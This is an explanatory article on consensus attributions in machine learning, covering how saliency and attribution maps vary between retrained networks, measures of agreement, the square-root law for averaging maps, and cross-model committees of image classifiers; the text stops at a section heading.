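# Consensus attributions: combining the explanations of several neural networks

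## Local attributions and how much they change when a network is retrained

A consensus attribution is a single explanation of a prediction, made by combining the explanations of several neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The weights have no obvious meaning, so researchers have developed methods that estimate which parts of an input a given output depended on. These methods explain one network at a time. Retraining the network on the same data usually produces one about as accurate as the first, but the same method may then pick out different parts of the same input. Researchers therefore combine the explanations of several such networks, hoping to keep what they share and discard what a single training run happened to produce.

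The benefit of combining explanations depends on how much they differ. Measurements range from almost complete agreement to almost none, partly because teams measured agreement in different ways.

### What a local attribution contains

A local attribution takes one input and gives each of its features (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for its contribution to the model's output. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, write it as a vector E(x) with one entry per feature of x. For an image, the scores can be drawn as a picture called a saliency map. Global importance instead describes how much a feature matters to a model over a whole dataset, and analysts often compute it as the average size of the local attributions.

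Suppose a spam filter receives a message with the words "free", "winner" and "meeting", and gives it a spam score 0.6 higher than it would give an empty message. An attribution might divide that 0.6 into +0.4 for "free", +0.3 for "winner" and −0.1 for "meeting". The owner then retrains the filter. The new filter gives the message the same score, but the attribution is now +0.1, +0.6 and −0.1. Both lists may be correct, since the second filter may depend more on "winner" than the first did.

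Several methods produce such scores, and they measure slightly different things. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) describes most of the common ones. The simplest method, input gradients, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, so a pixel scores highly if a tiny change to it would change the output a lot. The resulting maps tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to each of many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real image and accumulates the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each feature's accumulated gradient by the feature's total change from the baseline, so that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Grad-CAM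 works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. It uses gradients to weight the responses of the filters in a late layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which gives a coarse heat map of regions.

SHAP and LIME can be computed without gradients. SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the output when the feature is added to those already present, taken over all the orders in which features could be added. Software usually approximates this average because the number of orders is enormous. LIME makes altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, fits a linear model to the results, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. LIME is slow because one explanation takes many passes through the network.

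The experiments below also use occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how far the output falls. LRP distributes the output backwards through the layers to the input features, under rules that keep the total constant.

Rieger and Hansen then combined several of these methods on a single network, which differs from combining the attributions of several networks.

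### Seeds, retrained networks and the Rashomon set

Training a network starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. It often also uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the seed. From here on, "retrained networks" means networks that have the same design and training data and differ only in these random choices.

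That such networks can be equally accurate and still work differently is an instance of what the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001 called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. The corresponding set has a formal definition, which Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, state as follows:

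R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F stands for all models of a given kind, L(f) for the error of model f on data kept out of training, L* for the lowest error any model in F achieves, and ε for a tolerance the researcher picks. If the best network classifies 87% of the test cases correctly and ε is 0.01, every network with at least 86% accuracy belongs to the set. Some researchers measure the tolerance from a chosen reference model instead of the best one.

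Experimenters cannot list all the networks in F, so they train a pool and keep the members whose error is within ε of the best in the pool. They call the result an empirical Rashomon set. Apicella and colleagues caution that it contains only networks their training procedure can reach. Other good networks may exist that no seed would produce.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes three things that can change an attribution: retraining the model, applying a different explanation method to the same model, and switching to a different class of model, such as from decision trees to a linear formula.

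### Measures of agreement between two attributions

Three measures come up most often. Cosine similarity treats the two attributions as arrows and computes the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|). It is 1 when the scores are proportional, whatever their overall size. Rank correlation throws away the scores and compares only the order of the features. Top-k overlap looks at nothing except the k highest-scoring features of each attribution and computes the fraction they share:

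S_k(a, b) = |top-k(a) ∩ top-k(b)| / k

Some studies of text use the Pearson correlation, which equals the cosine after each list's mean is subtracted from its entries. The two spam filters show how much this choice affects the measured similarity.

| Measure | Value for the two spam filters |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.73 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.50 |
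| Top-1 overlap | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 |

A reader could report total agreement or total disagreement from the same six numbers, depending on the measure. On real inputs, each measure has its own weakness. Rank correlation counts every feature equally, including the thousands of pixels whose scores are close to zero and whose order is mostly noise. Top-k overlap depends on k, and the overlap expected by chance grows with k. Two random selections of 10% of the features will share 10% of their members on average. Readers therefore cannot directly compare figures from different studies.

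### How large the disagreement is

The result that later authors cite most often comes from *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022). *Agree to Disagree* retrained a DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, to detect edema (a build-up of fluid) on chest radiographs. With 77,483 labelled images, the networks reached an accuracy of about 75%. The main finding was a consistency of about 33% between networks that differed only in their training set-up.

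Consistency measures how hard it is to tell networks apart by their attributions. For each pair of networks, the team trained a simple classifier to guess, from an attribution alone, which of the two it came from. If the classifier is right with frequency M, the pair's separability is S = 2|M − 0.5|, and consistency is one minus the average separability over all pairs. Consistency is 1 if the classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. The consistency of 0.33 for SHAP therefore means that the classifier was right about 83% of the time, not that a third of the pixels matched. With Integrated Gradients, consistency fell to 0.17.

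Watson and colleagues compare the 33% with 94% for kernel methods, represented by a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose training problem has a single best solution. But they measured the support vector machine on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and did not train one on the radiographs. The gap is wider when both methods are tested on the digits. With SHAP, single neural networks of five designs had consistencies between 0 and 0.07, against 0.94 for the support vector machine. The networks were somewhat more accurate, at 95 to 99% against 94%. An ensemble of ten networks, which pools their outputs into one prediction, reached a consistency of only 0.22.

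The team designed this test to detect small changes, and it does. A guesser can succeed by exploiting a small but regular difference, such as a handful of pixels that one network always scores a little higher, even if the two maps look much alike to a doctor. A consistency of zero therefore means that the guesser can always tell two networks' attributions apart, though both may still highlight the same organs. The sample maps differ in the lungs and around the heart as well as in the background of the picture, so some of the variation would matter to a clinician. The team also checked whether the explanation methods caused the inconsistency. They scored the attributions on two standard tests of quality, found only a weak relation to consistency (correlations of 0.4 and −0.3), and took this as evidence that the networks themselves had learned different things.

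Text classifiers allow a more direct measurement. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) started from CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for a new task) 200 times to sort press articles into news and opinion. The seed set the starting weights of the small final part that classifies, the order of the articles, and which units dropout switched off. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, and the differences among the 100 most accurate models were not statistically significant.

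The team then computed LRP attributions for every word in two short news texts. They joined the attributions of one half of the models end to end, did the same for the other half, and correlated the two sequences, repeating this for 10,000 different arrangements of the models. Identical attributions would give a correlation of 1 and random ones 0. The correlation was 0.15 for the first text and 0.39 for the second, and keeping only the 100 most accurate models hardly changed this (0.15 and 0.42). In one article about a parliamentary motion, the models with seeds 1 and 2 gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the model with seed 3 gave most weight to nouns such as "government" and "European Union". All three classified the article correctly. For comparison, the team trained a logistic regression on nineteen linguistic features, which had an accuracy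 of 88.9% and gives identical explanations every time because its training has a unique solution.

Two texts are a weak basis for a general figure, and the gap between them suggests that the task and the input matter. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), from the same group, followed this up in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* with an artificial task of 10,000 ten-word sentences, in which one class always contained the name John and the other always James. The attributions of 100 equally accurate models were almost perfectly stable, with nearly all the weight on the name. The team then replaced James with a random word, so that only the absence of John identified the second class. Stability for that class dropped to about 0.7. On real texts, the explanations of classifiers that separate astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts differed significantly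 in stability from those of the news and opinion classifiers. The team suspects that the scientific abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains the difference.

The 0.7 is not directly comparable with the earlier results, because Loncour and colleagues correlate each model's attribution with the average attribution of all the others, and an average is less noisy than any single model's attribution. If all pairs of models have the same correlation r and there are many models, the correlation with the average is roughly the square root of r. A value of 0.7 then corresponds to about 0.5 between two individual models.

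The range is just as wide outside images and text. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trained 116 graph neural networks on driving scenes and kept the 32 that performed best. These networks take as input the objects in a scene and the relations between them. The paper compared complete feature rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. The networks scored 0.07, or 0.14 when only correct predictions counted. For 32 rankings, a W of 0.07 means an average rank correlation between pairs of only about 0.04. A set of 100 boosted decision trees scored 0.32, or 0.40 on correct predictions. Agreement was much higher on which few features matter most than on the full order, with chance-corrected values of 0.6 to 0.9.

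Attributions seem to be more stable at a coarser level in other fields too. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes, with four seeds for each design. Any two seeds gave the same most important stop only about half the time. For most designs, the dominant family of features was the same in 81 to 99% of cases, but for some networks that used one way of handling the route constraints, it was the same in only about 63%.

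None of these studies shows which random choice is responsible. Apicella and colleagues designed their experiment to find out. They used three tabular datasets and two collections of images:

- ISOLET, with 617 acoustic measurements of spoken letters
- Optical Recognition of Handwritten Digits, with 64 features
- Waveform, with 21 features and three classes
- Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothing
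- CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten kinds of object

They trained a plain network with two hidden layers on the tables and a ResNet-20, a compact convolutional network, on the images. Each pool held 100 networks, which differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, only in dropout, or in all three. With four batch sizes (the number of examples processed between weight updates), this makes 80 pools and 8,000 networks. The tolerance ε ran from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. They computed attributions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and LRP, and measured the overlap of the top 5, 10, 20 and 25% of features. They compared two networks only on inputs for which both predicted the same class, so a difference in attribution could not simply reflect different predictions.

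In their plots of the overlaps, networks that differed only in data order or in dropout generally shared more of their top features than networks with different starting weights, which shared about as few as networks in which everything varied. This order held across the four methods and all four values of k, except that conditions with similar overlaps occasionally swapped places. The gap was much smaller on the two image datasets. They suggest one possible reason, which is that the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image covers about 307 values, leaving more room for accidental matches. That cannot be the whole reason, since the expected chance overlap is 10% regardless of the number of features. They also point out that all the tabular datasets were used with one kind of network and all the image datasets with another, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the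 network design.

A larger Rashomon set does not imply less agreement between explanations. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights gave the smallest sets but the lowest agreement between attributions. The sets were small because accuracy varied more (on ISOLET the standard deviation was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, against 0.8 to 1.2 for the other two sources). Varying the data order mostly gave the largest sets, with higher agreement. On the images, a looser tolerance admitted many more networks, but the overlap between attributions stayed nearly the same.

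When attributions are combined, those from networks that share their starting weights will agree more than those from networks trained from scratch, and some of that agreement comes from the shared start. Sharing starting weights does not always produce agreement, though. All 200 text classifiers began from the same pre-trained CamemBERT, with fresh random weights only in the final part, and their attributions still had little in common.

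Correlated features are a known source of some of the variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (placing every feature above or below every other) at once. The task itself may also contribute. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) asked 42 French speakers to highlight the words that made them judge a text to be news or opinion, and compared the results on ten texts with the attributions of 100 retrained classifiers. The models' attributions were not systematically more variable than the people's highlights. People agreed more than the models did on the most important words, but less when every word was counted. If careful readers who reach the same verdict still highlight different words, there may be no single correct attribution for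 the networks to converge on.

### Explaining a model and explaining the data

Whether this disagreement is a defect depends on what the attribution is for. Watson and colleagues remark that explanation methods are meant to be truthful to the model, not to the data. Someone whose message the first spam filter blocked wants to know what that filter responded to. The list with +0.4 for "free" shows this, and what a retrained filter would have done doesn't matter for that purpose. An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what a particular model computes, and stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained. Both lists in the example may be perfectly faithful, but the explanation is not stable because they differ. Averaging them gives (+0.25, +0.45, −0.1), which doesn't describe either filter.

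A linguist who wants to know which words mark spam in general, by contrast, uses the filter as an instrument, so variation due to the random seed is a nuisance to her. A score that disappears when the filter is retrained is weak evidence about spam, and averaging scores over many filters looks like an obvious remedy.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), call these two settings "model explanation" and "data discovery". For data discovery, they warn that networks trained on the same data are not independent, so a feature they all share has less support than the number of networks suggests. When the team trained networks on separate parts of a dataset to restore some independence, the quality of the combined explanations did not change meaningfully. However, they measured quality by masking the highlighted patches of an image and recording how much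 a model's predictions changed. This tests whether an explanation fits the model, but cannot show whether the patches matter to the task itself.

The two aims are sometimes hard to separate. Bogaert and colleagues imagine an automated court judgment for which equally good models yield many different explanations. A faithful explanation of the model in use would be correct but still partly arbitrary, because another seed would have produced a different explanation of the same verdict. Spieker and colleagues propose asking what reasons a good model could have for a prediction, instead of why this particular model made it. The explanation would then cover the whole Rashomon set rather than a single model, and the person affected by the decision may not accept that change.

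Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who combines attributions also publish the spread, either as a standard deviation across networks or as the share of networks in which a feature ranked in the top k. The two spam filters would then yield a combined score of 0.25 for "free" with a standard deviation of 0.15, and readers could see how much the filters' scores for that word differ.

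## Averaging the saliency maps of thirty retrained image classifiers

The most direct way to build a consensus attribution is to train the same network many times and average the maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much the saliency maps of image classifiers vary between seeds, and how much averaging reduces this variation, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. Their aim is to use saliency maps for data discovery. For example, a network might learn to predict from tissue images how a tumour will respond to a drug, and its saliency maps could then suggest which visible features the response depends on.

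### The saliency map as a random variable

Woerl and colleagues write training as a function, θ = T(θ₀, D). Here D is the dataset, θ₀ the random starting weights, T the training procedure with its other random choices, and θ the final weights. A saliency method turns the trained network f_θ and an image x into a map S(f_θ, x) with one score per pixel. Because θ₀ and T are random, the map is random too, and each new seed draws another map from the same distribution. The map they want is the mean over all seeds:

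μ = E[ S(f_θ, x) ]

The variance around that mean, again pixel by pixel, is:

σ² = E[ (S(f_θ, x) − μ)² ]

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall size of the two:

R = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

The double bars denote the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At R = 1, the part of a map common to all seeds is as large as a single network's typical deviation from it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the inverse idea, the coefficient of variation, which combines the standard deviation and mean of an ensemble's maps.

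The ratio R determines the approximate cosine similarity between two networks' maps. The maps of two independently trained networks share only μ, so their expected dot product is ‖μ‖², while each map has an expected squared length of ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖². Their cosine similarity is therefore roughly R² / (1 + R²). A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a similarity of 0.2, a ratio of 1 to 0.5, and a ratio of 3 to 0.9.

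### The square-root law

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the scores that n networks give to one pixel. Each has mean μ and variance σ², so their average also has mean μ. The variances of independent quantities add up, which gives the sum of the scores a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the average is σ²/n and its standard deviation is σ/√n. This holds at every pixel. Averaging therefore leaves ‖μ‖ unchanged and divides ‖σ‖ by √n:

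Rₙ = √n · R

Thirty networks raise the ratio about 5.5-fold and fifty about 7-fold. Doubling the ratio always takes four times as many networks.

Suppose that the scores different networks give to a pixel follow a bell curve with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5. About one network in three would then give the pixel a negative score. The average score from 30 networks would have a standard deviation of 0.09 and would be negative about once in 70 attempts.

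*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) had already found that the saliency maps of ensembles resemble each other more than those of single models, and that the similarity grows linearly with the number of members. The square-root law also predicts nearly linear growth for small ensembles, because two separate averages of n maps have a cosine similarity of about nR² / (1 + nR²). This is roughly nR² while nR² is small, and it levels off near 1 as n grows.

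The law does not show that μ is worth knowing. An error that all the networks share, for example because of misleading data, becomes part of μ and counts as signal. If the networks fall into groups with very different maps, the average may match none of them. For input gradients, however, the mean map is exactly the gradient map of an ensemble that averages the networks' outputs, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The map is faithful to that ensemble even if no single network computes anything like it.

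### Results for eight saliency methods

Woerl and colleagues used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet, at 128 × 128 pixels. On each dataset, they trained 30 networks of each of three architectures: VGG19, a plain convolutional network with 19 layers, and ResNet18 and ResNet101, which have 18 and 101 layers and connections that let signals skip some of them. The 30 ResNet18 networks trained for the first experiment on Imagenette had similar validation accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%.

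The team computed the ratio for each validation image and averaged the results. To save time, they used a tenth of the validation images for Integrated Gradients, and 50 images for LIME and SmoothGrad (which they applied on top of Integrated Gradients). They also tested DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's response to the image with its response to a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. The last column of the table applies the square-root law to the published ratios for ResNet18.

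| Method | Ratio, range over all six combinations | Ratio, ResNet18 on Imagenette | Networks needed for a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.42 | 0.386 | 61 |
| Input gradients | 0.44–0.59 | 0.589 | 26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.45–0.98 | 0.650 | 22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47–0.88 | 0.681 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58–0.74 | 0.695 | 19 |
| LIME | 0.61–1.00 | 0.997 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61–1.25 | 1.171 | 7 |
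| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82–3.17 | 2.363 | 2 |

For input gradients, the noise was roughly twice the signal. Only Grad-CAM had a signal-to-noise ratio above 1, and even its top-layer version sometimes fell below 1 (0.816 for VGG19 on CIFAR-10). The ratio differed between classes of image but did not correlate with prediction quality, so a confident, correct prediction does not indicate that a retrained network would produce a similar map.

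A single ratio cannot show what kind of noise a map contains. Fine speckle would hardly change how a person reads the map, but a highlighted region that moved to another part of the picture would. Woerl and colleagues therefore also computed the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, on four images. The methods ranked in much the same order, except that LIME did somewhat worse. For one picture of a golf ball, the areas that different networks highlighted barely overlapped. The researchers chose such examples by hand for their large variation, so the pictures show that the problem exists but not that it is typical.

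SHAP had the lowest ratio for every network and dataset, even though it has a stronger theoretical basis than most of its rivals. Woerl and colleagues suggest that the two facts may be connected, because a method that describes precisely what a network uses will also show how networks differ. SHAP's maps may therefore be faithful without being stable. Random sampling may also contribute. SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad normally rely on random samples, but the formulation treats the saliency method as deterministic, so any variation from sampling would count as training noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources by using one seed for training the model and another for the explainer's sampling. Applying that protocol to the thirty classifiers would show how much of SHAP's noise comes from the networks.

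Grad-CAM's lead may also be partly an artefact of the method. Its coarse maps smooth out small differences, and its usual form sets negative scores to zero, which tends to raise the ratio. Even if every pixel received a random score between 0 and 1, unrelated to the image, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, for a ratio of 1.7. The visual comparison does support a real difference, since the top-layer maps clearly varied less than the others. In places, though, they still differed enough to suggest different interpretations.

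Woerl and colleagues also used averaging to generate images. They altered an input image step by step to raise the score of one class, following the average gradient of 20 ResNet18 networks instead of a single network's gradient. The resulting images were often cleaner and seemed to contain more complete features of the class. They offer this as an intuitive analogy and do not claim that it is rigorous.

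### How many networks are enough

With SHAP and ResNet18 on Imagenette, a single network has a ratio of 0.386. Averaging 30 networks raises this to 0.386 × √30, or about 2.1. If two research groups each trained 30 networks, their average maps would have a cosine similarity of about 0.82, compared with 0.13 if each had trained one. A ratio of 3 requires (3 / 0.386)² networks, which rounds up to 61.

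These figures are slightly too high, because averaging the maps of 30 networks gives only a noisy estimate of μ. For n networks, the expected squared length of the estimate is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²/n. Even if the maps had nothing in common and μ were zero at every pixel, the measured ratio would be about 1/√30, or 0.18. Woerl and colleagues observed the same effect when they plotted the length of the average map against the number of networks. The length dropped as they added the first few networks, which they took as a sign of uncorrelated noise. But their ratio doesn't correct for the noise that remains after averaging 30 maps.

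An approximate correction subtracts 1/n from the square of the published ratio:

R ≈ √(R²_published − 1/n)

For SHAP on ResNet18, the correction lowers the ratio from 0.386 to 0.34. Averaging 30 networks then gives a ratio of 1.9, and reaching a ratio of 3 takes 78 networks rather than 61. High ratios hardly change, and the correction matters most for the lowest value in the study, SHAP with VGG19 on CIFAR-10, which falls from 0.252 to 0.17. Woerl and colleagues state that averaging 30 networks pushes all their ratios well above 1. The published 0.252 would rise to 1.4, but the corrected value only reaches about 0.95, and a ratio of 3 would take about 300 networks. The correction is rough because the published figures are averages over many images, but a study planned around the lowest ratios will probably need more networks than the table suggests.

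### Width, depth and the source of the noise

To see which properties of a network make its gradients noisy, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 small networks of each design on Fashion-MNIST. The designs had one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. Some networks had ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Others had neither and were therefore linear.

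Wider networks had higher ratios in every design, and the ratio seemed to grow roughly with the square root of the width. The team's explanation is that a wide network already averages over many parallel paths. More layers lowered the ratio, and adding either ReLU or max-pooling lowered it sharply. The simplest linear networks, whose training problem is convex and so has no inferior local solutions, had by far the highest ratios. Their high ratios fit the near-perfect consistency that Watson and colleagues found for support vector machines. The results do not show whether nonlinear networks amplify small numerical differences during training or settle into different solutions.

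The effect of depth is less clear for the larger networks. ResNet101 had noisier input gradients than ResNet18 on both datasets, but its top-layer Grad-CAM maps on Imagenette were more stable (3.17 against 2.36).

In a separate test, the team gave every ResNet18 the same starting weights and let the other random choices vary. The average ratio for input gradients was 0.830, compared with 0.694 when the starting weights varied as well. The highlighted features still moved around, so the starting weights are not the only cause. Fixing the starting weights raises the ratio in two ways, because their effect on the maps is removed from the noise and added to the mean, where it counts as signal. Let M be the squared length of the mean map when the starting weights vary, and B the variance they cause, with the total variance set to 1. Then M = 0.694² and (M + B) / (1 − B) ≈ 0.830², which gives a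 B of about 0.12. The starting weights therefore probably cause only a small share of the variance, about an eighth on this rough calculation. Apicella and colleagues likewise found that the choice of random source to vary mattered much less for images than for tables.

The absolute values also call for caution. For input gradients with ResNet18 on Imagenette, the main results give 0.589, but the baseline in the test of starting weights is 0.694. Woerl and colleagues do not explain the difference. When they trained 30 more ResNet18 networks on Imagenette with a slower, more conventional optimiser, the ratio was 0.79. They call this ratio similar, and the result does show that their fast training schedule did not create the noise. But the gap between 0.589 and 0.79 is larger than the one they attribute to the starting weights. Replacing one kind of normalisation layer with another changed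 the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.702.

### Influences that remain in the average

Woerl and colleagues call their paper essentially a negative result and warn against treating the averaged map as the truth about the data. They average over starting weights and the random choices of training, but keep the architecture, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and dataset fixed, so the effects of these on the maps remain in μ. They write that one would ideally average over architectures too, but that it is hard to say which ones to include. They also tested few datasets and architectures. An initial experiment suggested that a method that searches for the most informative mask over an image is less affected by training noise, but they left a full comparison to later work.

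They also left vision transformers to later work. These networks cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and let the tokens exchange information in every layer. Recent studies of transformers address closely related questions but don't measure a signal-to-noise ratio across seeds.

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) examine a popular way of looking inside vision transformers, which applies the network's final classification step to each patch token separately. The resulting map is not strictly an attribution, since a patch's score does not measure how much the patch contributed to the output. People nevertheless read it like a saliency map and expect the patches on an elephant to score highest for "elephant". They call a map aligned if the object's patches score higher on average than the background, and inverted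 if they score lower. A standard ViT-B/16 classifier produced aligned maps for 98.4% of images, compared with 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a different optimisation procedure. Almost all the classifiers they compared had accuracies above 88%, so poor training does not explain the inversion.

Thirty seeds of the second recipe might well agree, and their average would then be a clean map of the background. In this case a training setting has the decisive influence, and averaging over seeds does not remove its effect. In controlled experiments with artificial data, Schaffer and colleagues also found that the task and the data determine only the probability that a training run ends in an aligned or an inverted solution. They proved for a toy transformer that infinitely many sets of weights implement the same optimal rule, some with aligned maps and some with inverted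 ones. Where both outcomes occur, averaging the maps would cancel much of what each one shows.

Grad-CAM's stability also may not carry over to transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) scored the robustness of attribution methods on several network designs, with higher scores meaning less stable maps. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, although a few extreme images accounted for most of the higher score. Another method, Attention Rollout, was very stable on the same transformer, but its maps were nearly flat and did not locate anything. The benchmark used a single seed, so it measured a different kind of stability than Woerl and colleagues' study did.

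### Cheaper alternatives to full retraining

Woerl and colleagues could train 30 networks on a single desktop computer because the images were small and their fast training schedule needed roughly a tenth of the usual computation. They chose plain averaging for its simplicity, though they describe it as inefficient. For larger networks, researchers have looked for ways to get many saliency maps from one training run.

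One family of methods draws samples from around a single trained network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes two. Snapshot ensembles save copies of the network at several points during one training run. SWAG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights that the network passes through late in training and samples new weights from it. The review notes that the samples usually stay close to one solution and are less diverse than independently trained networks. Running SWAG on several independent networks recovers much of the difference. These findings concern the quality of predictions and their uncertainty, but the arithmetic of averaging suggests the same for saliency maps. With m independent training runs and k samples around each, the variance of the average is roughly

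B/m + W/(mk)

where B is now the variance between runs and W the variance among samples from the same run. More samples reduce only the second term. A thousand samples around one network still leave B untouched.

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, apply sampling to a network already in use, which recognises voltage faults in a power grid. The Laplace approximation measures how steeply the training loss rises around the trained weights and samples more widely in directions where it rises slowly. Measuring this curvature takes one pass over the training data and no retraining. Three sampled networks all recognised a signal with both a flicker and a voltage sag, but their occlusion maps disagreed on whether the flicker, the sag or both had led to the classification. Chen and colleagues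 combine the maps by taking a percentile of the sampled scores at each moment of the signal, rather than the mean. A low percentile is high only where nearly all the samples give a high score. This located sags and short oscillations more sharply, but the benefit for other faults depended on the type.

Sampling and retraining can produce different combined maps. For each image, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) drew 100 LRP maps from 100 separately trained networks, 100 from a Laplace approximation, and 100 from one network with dropout left on. The combined maps differed between the three methods.

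Retraining only the last part of a network also reduces computation. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, froze six pre-trained image networks and trained a small added part ten times on each to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. Within each design, the Grad-CAM maps of the ten versions had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, and the LIME maps between 0.76 and 0.88. The Grad-CAM correlation for VGG19 was 0.99, whereas the ratios that Woerl and colleagues report for fully retrained VGG19 networks correspond to cosine similarities of only about 0.40 and 0.65. The tasks and measures differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the disagreement arises in the layers that Re Depaolini and Hasson kept frozen. Averaging such maps takes little computation and gives a stable result, but that result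 is specific to the frozen network.

Computing the explanations can also take up most of the processing time. For their combined ensemble of 60 networks, Re Depaolini and Hasson masked each image around every pixel at three scales, which took several hours per image. When they tried LIME as a faster substitute, its maps correlated with the slow ones at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

Researchers studying a whole dataset may not need stable maps for each image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares models by correlating the importance they give to image regions across a dataset. Most of these correlations were stable over several seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, even though individual maps varied.

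## A committee of more than eighty image classifiers of different designs

Woerl and colleagues averaged over random seeds and kept the architecture fixed. In *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) instead took more than eighty classifiers of different designs, explained each one's prediction for the same picture, and averaged the explanations. They then scored each network by how closely its own explanation resembled the average.

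The main committee consisted of 81 networks trained on ImageNet and taken from a public library. They ranged from small networks for phones to ResNets with 200 layers, and their accuracy ranged from 50.7% to 80.3%. The team left out very large networks and any that did not take images of 224 × 224 pixels. A second committee of 85 networks classified the birds in CUB-200-2011, a photograph collection that includes an outline of the bird in every picture. The team fine-tuned these networks from ImageNet networks, using the same settings for all of them.

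### How the committee's explanations become a consensus

Li and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice, once with LIME and once with SmoothGrad. For images, LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and gives each patch a score. If L_jk is the score of patch k for network j, and there are m networks, the consensus score of the patch is:

c_k = (1/m) Σ_j L_jk² / ‖L_j‖

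SmoothGrad scores single pixels. Here the team rescaled each network's map to run from 0 to 1 before averaging:

c_k = (1/m) Σ_j (L_jk − min L_j) / (max L_j − min L_j)

Each network then receives a consensus score, which is the average similarity between its explanation and c over all images. For LIME, similarity is measured by cosine similarity. For SmoothGrad, it is exp(−½(‖L_j − c‖/σ)²), which equals 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by σ. On ImageNet, the SmoothGrad scores lay between 0.02 and 0.04, so they are useful only for ranking networks.

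Suppose three networks recognise a bird in a picture with three patches, and LIME gives the scores below.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C | Plain average | LIME consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Body | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Branch | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Consensus score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.76 | | |

Each network's list has a length of 0.9, so the consensus for the head is (0.36 + 0.64 + 0.16) / 0.9, divided by 3, or 0.43. The consensus gives most weight to the bird, as intended. But squaring removes the signs, so network C's value for the branch raises the branch's consensus score even though, in network C, the branch counts against the species. C then gets a low consensus score, mostly because of that sign. With +0.4 for the branch, it would score 0.91.

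The LIME formula also doesn't put the networks on an equal scale. If all of B's scores doubled, its squares would quadruple while its length only doubled, so its contribution to the consensus would double. The head would rise to 0.67 and the body only to 0.43. The SmoothGrad formula avoids this problem because every map runs from 0 to 1, though a single extreme pixel can push all the others in a map close to zero.

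### Agreement with the birds' outlines

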